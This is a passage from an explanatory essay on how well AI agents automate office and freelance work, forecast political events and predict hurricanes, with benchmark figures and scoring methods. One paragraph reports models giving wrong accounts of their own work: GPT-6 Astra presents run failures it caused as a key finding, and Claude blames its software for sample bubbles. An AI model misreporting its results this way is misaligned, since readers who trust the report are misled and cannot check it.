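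Epoch AI graded the models' work against the same requirements it uses for its staff, and a model had to meet all of them before Epoch AI would consider leaving the task to it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. It adds that this does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. Epoch AI would have sent back the work on every task for correction if a person had submitted it.

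GPT-6 Astra made the most serious error in a pilot experiment it ran on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude made a similar mistake at Genentech when it blamed its software for bubbles in the samples. In both cases, the model had correct data but explained it wrongly. This kind of error is worse than a missing paragraph because a reader who trusts the report has no reason to look for it.

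Fable 5.1's main failure in graphic design was producing a cluttered chart with too much information, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's clean, simple charts. The examples were in the house style, but they included no written guidance on how much to leave out. In general, the models did better on well-defined work such as programming and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment.

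The models worked under harder conditions than most new employees, who can usually ask a colleague for help and revise a draft. But Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 got it right on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, so anyone who looks only at the remaining tasks will underestimate how much the models have taken over.

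### Freelance projects that a client would pay for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) covers many more occupations. It tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

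The index gives no credit for partial success, which makes it stricter than Epoch AI's percentages. HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) illustrates this rule with the example that nobody will pay for even an attractive window design if its dimensions are wrong.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reports that nearly half of the work was poor, more than a third was incomplete, and nearly one project in five had a basic technical fault such as a corrupt file. It attributes many of the failures to a lack of long-term memory and to weak visual understanding. For example, an agent that can't see that two labels overlap won't move them. In January, Jason Hausenloy, one of the index's researchers, told The Washington Post (2026) that models were "not close to being able to automate real jobs".

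The scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16 percent as the best result eight months after the launch. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gives about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The rise to 16 percent was only partly due to better models. By then the agents could also operate more than 30 professional programs, including the 3D software Blender, and had up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Claudius's second agent, Cash, helped little, perhaps because Cash had no finished product to inspect and no brief to compare it with.

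The all-or-nothing rule also makes progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose every project had ten requirements, a model was equally likely to meet each one, and the client rejected the work if any was missing. A model that completed 2.5 percent of projects would then be meeting about 69 percent of the requirements, since 0.69¹⁰ is roughly 0.025. One that completed 41.3 percent would be meeting 91.5 percent. A model that met 65 percent, like the leaders in Epoch AI's October test, would complete only 1.3 percent of such projects. To complete 95 percent, it would have to meet 99.5 percent of the requirements. Real errors cluster, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that many remaining failures may be close to acceptable work.

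### Whether the remaining failures will last

These failures may be temporary. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, and developers can find and fix faults like the corrupt files of 2025. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the new model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, sees a clear advantage over Opus 5.5 on long and difficult tasks, where agents used to fail, but little advantage in everyday use.

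Differences among current models also support this reading. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents work through simulated nine-hour days, with changing duties and company rules to follow. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. All 18 are language models, so the weaker ones' failures can't be due to a fixed limit shared by all language models.

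The other reading is that agents fail mostly where context is unwritten, feedback is slow or other people have their own aims. Bing Liu, director of research at Scale AI, told Tech Brew (2025) that ambiguous briefs, complex tools and long tasks gave agents the most trouble. Epoch AI found a similar division a year later, when models were far better. The Remote Labor Index barely tests how agents handle unwritten context, because clients who hire strangers online have to put nearly everything in the brief. Its tasks are therefore the ones that are easiest to hand over in writing.

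Slow feedback is a problem because a model's training has normally ended before the results of its decisions arrive. Claudius could write itself a note, but had to find it and act on it later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. By July, the test had found little evidence that they learn from experience. Models have improved much faster at *Slay the Spire*, a video game released nearly a decade ago. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic level. People have written less about this year's sequel. On its hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs, compared with about 95 percent for top human players.

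The second phase of Project Vend is the best evidence on how well language models understand other people's aims, because Claudius improved much more with honest customers than with dishonest ones. But it used models from 2025, and a company could train a model to be a tougher shopkeeper. Nobody has published a comparable test of Fable 5.2 with customers who are trying to cheat it.

Both readings can be partly right, since failures can cluster in these places and still become rarer. On present evidence, the first reading fits work that comes with a complete written brief quite well. It is much less certain for other office work, because the fastest gains come on tests that leave out most of what makes that work difficult.

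To test which of the two readings is right, researchers could sort tasks by whether the context is written down, how soon the result is known, and whether anyone involved wants the agent to fail. Tasks in every group should take a skilled person the same amount of time. Successive models would then attempt them with the same tools and instructions. If scores in all groups rise at a similar pace, the limits are temporary. If scores on tasks with written context approach 100 percent while the others level off, the second reading is right.

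Two smaller experiments would help identify the cause. Epoch AI could write down the unwritten rules of its charts and give the same model the same task again. If the clutter disappeared, the model had lacked information rather than judgment. Anthropic could run the shop for a year without changing the model, bring in new customers every month who can make money by fooling it, and record whether it still falls in December for the tricks that worked in January.

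## Forecasting political events and hurricanes

A forecast can be checked against what happens, whereas someone has to judge whether a chart is too cluttered or a discount too generous. Forecasting is also a strict test of how accurately a model understands the world, because no text contains the answer when the model makes its prediction. Political events and hurricanes are useful to compare because the evidence about a coming election is mostly polls, speeches and news reports, while the evidence about a coming storm is mostly measurements of wind, pressure and temperature.

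### Scoring a probability

Forecasters usually give a probability rather than a plain yes or no. The Brier score compares that probability, *p*, with the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

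A forecaster who overstates or understates a probability can expect a worse Brier score. If an event has an 80 percent chance, saying 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while saying 1 or 0.6 gives 0.20. The Brier score therefore rewards calibration, unlike the right-or-wrong marking that leads models to guess. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of AI forecasting in simulated worlds, traces the score to a 1950 article by G. W. Brier in the *Monthly Weather Review*, so political forecasters borrowed it from meteorology.

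### Questions that nobody can look up

Testing a model on past events is risky because the answers can leak. A model trained in late 2026 may have read who won that year's Senate races, and a search engine may return an article written after the event even when researchers ask only for older pages. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using only questions about events that are still in the future when forecasters submit their predictions. Software generates 1,000 questions and regularly updates them. For comparison, members of the public and superforecasters (experts with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) answered a random 200 of the questions.

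Some of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of events such as a ceasefire. The software generates the rest by filling templates from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and similar records. A system does not appear on the main leaderboard until 50 days after it submits its forecasts.

The leaderboard allows search, extra training and combinations of several models. It therefore measures language models with tools, not language models alone.

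### The gap to expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 points on the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117. A preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later, about the same as a forecaster who gave every actual outcome a probability of 68 percent. From this trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range of January 2026 to November 2027.

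They seem to have been early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On database questions, AI systems had caught up in May, and 17 submissions were ahead on a preliminary leaderboard. Market questions are probably the better test of judgment, because they often concern events without close precedents, while database questions reward looking up many figures.

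A statistically indistinguishable result does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. If DeepMind's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least the observed margin about 14 percent of the time by chance. For Cassi's system, the figure is 41 percent. Both probabilities are too high to establish that the superforecasters are more accurate.

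The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the Forecasting Research Institute is comparing improving machines with a single group of people from 2024. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this dispute, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The original superforecasters and the newest models have answered no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust their scores for question difficulty. An error of one or two hundredths of a point in that adjustment would be as large as the gap between the superforecasters and the models.

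The forecasting website Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, with people and AI systems answering the same questions in the same week. From January to April 2026, 173 bots answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then combined the ten best bots into one team, the professionals into another, and scored each question as

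100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

If the professionals gave the outcome an 80 percent chance and the bots gave it 72 percent, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.9), or about −10.5. The table gives the average score for each tournament that had a professional team.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
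| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In mid-2025 the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. But the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. The best bots also ran on models, such as GPT-5.4, that are no longer the leading ones.

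Together, the two tests make it likely that the best systems now forecast political and economic events about as well as expert teams, but they don't yet show that the systems are better.

### What averaging, search and market prices add

Part of this progress comes from simple additions to the language model. Metaculus's own bots forecast each question five times and submit a combined answer. Suppose the five answers are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the event happens. Their Brier scores average 0.06, but the Brier score of their mean, 0.8, is 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the figures are 0.66 and 0.64. The mean's score is always at least as good as the average of the individual scores, because disagreements partly cancel out.

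Averaging can't remove an error that all the answers share, and weaker forecasters bring new errors. A team of the two best bots beat the best bot alone, teams of up to about ten did similarly well, and larger ones did worse. Reasoning for longer also helped, raising the score in all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort.

It is less clear how much search improves forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, calls effective search arguably the most critical part of forecasting. Without search, a model whose training ended in spring can't have read about a minister's resignation in autumn. Yet when Metaculus tested DeepSeek-R1 with eleven research setups, including one with no research, most of the differences in performance were small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model, and it received one batch of search results instead of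 following up on what it found. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, discards irrelevant or outdated results, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. A search process like that may well help more, but the DeepSeek test didn't include one.

The software around the language model now matters more than it did. In spring 2025, the best bot with only a single fixed prompt came 2nd out of 96. A year later it came 18th out of 173.

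For a question from a prediction market, the most useful aid may be the market price, which combines the opinions of many people with something to lose. ForecastBench gives forecasters this price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and found that 442 would have scored better by copying it. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none reliably beat the price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Their similar scores on market questions may therefore depend heavily on the price both were given. This objection doesn't apply to the database questions, which have no market price to copy, or to the close result at Metaculus between two teams facing the same questions.

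### How the hurricane model works

Traditional hurricane models calculate how air moves and exchanges heat, using equations from physics and a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's model learns from past weather instead, and contains neither those equations nor any text. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe the method behind it, which works as follows:

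1. The network receives two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. A grid with points about 28 kilometres apart covers the Earth, and each point has 84 numbers, including the temperature, wind and humidity at 13 heights. A snapshot has about 87 million numbers in all.
2. From these, the network predicts the snapshot six hours later.
3. It adds its prediction to the input, drops the oldest snapshot, and predicts the next one. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.
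4. To produce a different scenario, the software feeds 32 random numbers into the network at every step. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, so the changes in one place fit those in another. Four separately trained networks each produce a share of the scenarios, since any one of them may have learned something wrong.

Written as a formula, with X₀ and X₋₁ as the two starting snapshots, the probability of a whole sequence of weather is

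P(X₁, …, X_T | X₀, X₋₁) = P(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × P(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × P(X_T | X_T₋₁, X_T₋₂)

This is almost the same as the formula for a language model, but with snapshots instead of tokens. The networks also use a version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Each has about 180 million adjustable numbers, roughly a fortieth as many as the small Qwen model that simulated household tasks. The hurricane model is evidence both for Sutskever's view that learning to predict can produce a very good model of the world and for LeCun's view that the data should not be text.

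The network is trained with the continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score. To calculate it, one scores the predicted probability that the wind will stay below a given speed, then adds up these scores over every possible speed. In training, the network makes two predictions, and the penalty is their average error minus half the difference between them. If it predicts winds of 60 and 70 knots and the real wind is 50, the penalty is 15 − 5 = 10. Two predictions of 65 would have the same average error but a penalty of 15, because there is no difference between them to subtract. Over many examples, the network does best when its predictions vary about as much as the weather does.

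For hurricanes, DeepMind also trained the model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, so that it predicts a storm's path, strength and size directly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model now produces 1,000 scenarios per storm, up from 50 in 2025, and that a single 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one chip. If a town gets hurricane-force winds in 300 of the scenarios, the forecast puts the chance at 30 percent. The block-tower program similarly counted how many of its simulated tables lost more yellow blocks.

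The model also relies on physics-based models. Weather agencies use them to fill large gaps in measurements of the atmosphere, and their output supplied most of the model's training data and still supplies the snapshots from which its forecasts start. In *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026), Ferran Alet of DeepMind says that physics models are very good at describing the past and present, while AI is better at predicting the future from those descriptions. *Google DeepMind Just Rolled Out Its Most Accurate AI Global Weather Model* (Gil, 2026) reports that a newer version, WeatherNext 3, uses raw satellite data to make a forecast every hour.

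### The model against official forecasts

DeepMind published its main results in *Nature* in August 2026. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of path, strength and the extent of strong winds were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A one-day gain had previously taken about a decade.

The 2026 season confirmed that the model improved forecasts of hurricane paths. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, through September 6, the model's five-day track errors were up to 30 percent smaller than those of the official forecasts from the US National Hurricane Center. By then, the center had already added the model to some of the blends of forecasts that its staff consult when making official forecasts, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). The model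 predicted storm strength only as accurately as the official forecasts did, and HCCA, a blend that corrects other models' known biases, was more accurate than either.

Hurricane Isaias showed the same pattern in October. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the actual location, Destin, Florida. The two main physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). But the center's director said in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) that the center's own blend predicted the storm's strength better.

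James Franklin, who compiled the season's figures, and Wallace Hogsett, whose company analysed Isaias, are former hurricane center officials and co-authors of DeepMind's paper. That is no reason to doubt the numbers, because track errors are easy to check, but an outside evaluation is still useful. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the insurer AXA and the French research institute INRIA, tested DeepMind's general weather model without the special training on storm records. The model gave better track forecasts than the leading European physics-based system for about 90 percent of 41 storms from 2025.

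The same evaluation suggests that strength is harder to forecast because weather models, like language models, are limited by their training data. The general model underestimated the strongest winds, and its errors resembled those in the historical data it was first trained on, which also makes cyclones too weak. Further training on better data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The European weather centre's own AI model has the same problem, which *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes as persistent across such models.

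It is harder to tell whether the hurricane model has learned any physics, since the orbit network also predicted well with the wrong forces. Chalumeau and colleagues checked one physical relationship, that stronger winds go with lower pressure at a storm's centre. The AI models reproduced it quite well, even though they got the storms' strength wrong. Their lead over the physics-based system was also larger around cyclones than over the globe as a whole, which would be surprising if they had only memorised ordinary weather. Nobody knows exactly how the models do this, and DeepMind says it has yet to explain how a 28-kilometre grid can capture a storm's strength, which depends on much smaller processes near the core.

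### What human forecasters still add

Judging by this year's figures, human forecasters no longer improve the predicted path of a typical storm, but they do make the forecast steadier. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but at first its predictions varied far more from one run to the next. The hurricane center issues an update every six hours, and a county that starts an evacuation in the morning can't easily call it off at noon and restart it in the evening. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a shift continues, even though they know that waiting makes the forecast somewhat less accurate (Lowry).

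They also choose which models suit a particular storm and use live data from aircraft and satellites to work out its current structure. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, told AFP that this makes the specialist "more important than ever" (eNCA). His claim is hard to reconcile with a 30 percent gap in path forecasts. It is more convincing for forecasting strength, where blends still perform better, and for deciding whom to warn.

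### Written evidence and measured evidence

None of these hurricane comparisons included a language model, so they don't show how well one would do. But having a language model write out the forecast number by number is unattractive because it would take so many tokens. If each number in a snapshot took two tokens, one 15-day scenario would need about 10 billion tokens, and a thousand scenarios would need 10 trillion, which is half of LeCun's estimate for all the text used to train a typical language model.

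A language model could estimate a storm's path from a short written description, but the description would leave out most of the winds that steer the storm. It could also find and repeat the hurricane center's latest forecast, but the accuracy would come from the center's forecast. If it wrote its own weather simulation, it would at best reproduce the kind of physics-based system that DeepMind's model recently outperformed.

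How well a language model can forecast depends less on the subject of the question than on the form of the evidence. One question in the Metaculus tournament was where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. Although this is about weather, a language model with search can compete because published monthly figures and climate reports provide much of the evidence needed.

Political events also lack the data that make a specialised model possible. Weather models have 87 million new numbers to learn from every six hours, and the same processes recur in every storm. A particular coalition collapses only once, and judging how likely it is to survive may take some knowledge of the budget, the party leader's health and a similar crisis thirty years ago. Text covers all of these at least roughly, and a language model can connect them without anyone designing a separate system for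 coalitions.

Specialised models provide precision in biology as well as in weather forecasting. AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins after learning from shapes that scientists had measured in laboratories.

Language models have begun to use such systems as tools. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3*, the new weather model supplies forecasts to Google's products, including Gemini. Someone in Destin could ask Gemini whether an elderly parent should leave on Thursday, and the weather model would supply the chance of dangerous winds there. Gemini would still have to find the evacuation order, allow for the parent's oxygen machine and the traffic on the bridge, and report the probability correctly. It could make a mistake in any of these steps even if the storm forecast were perfect.
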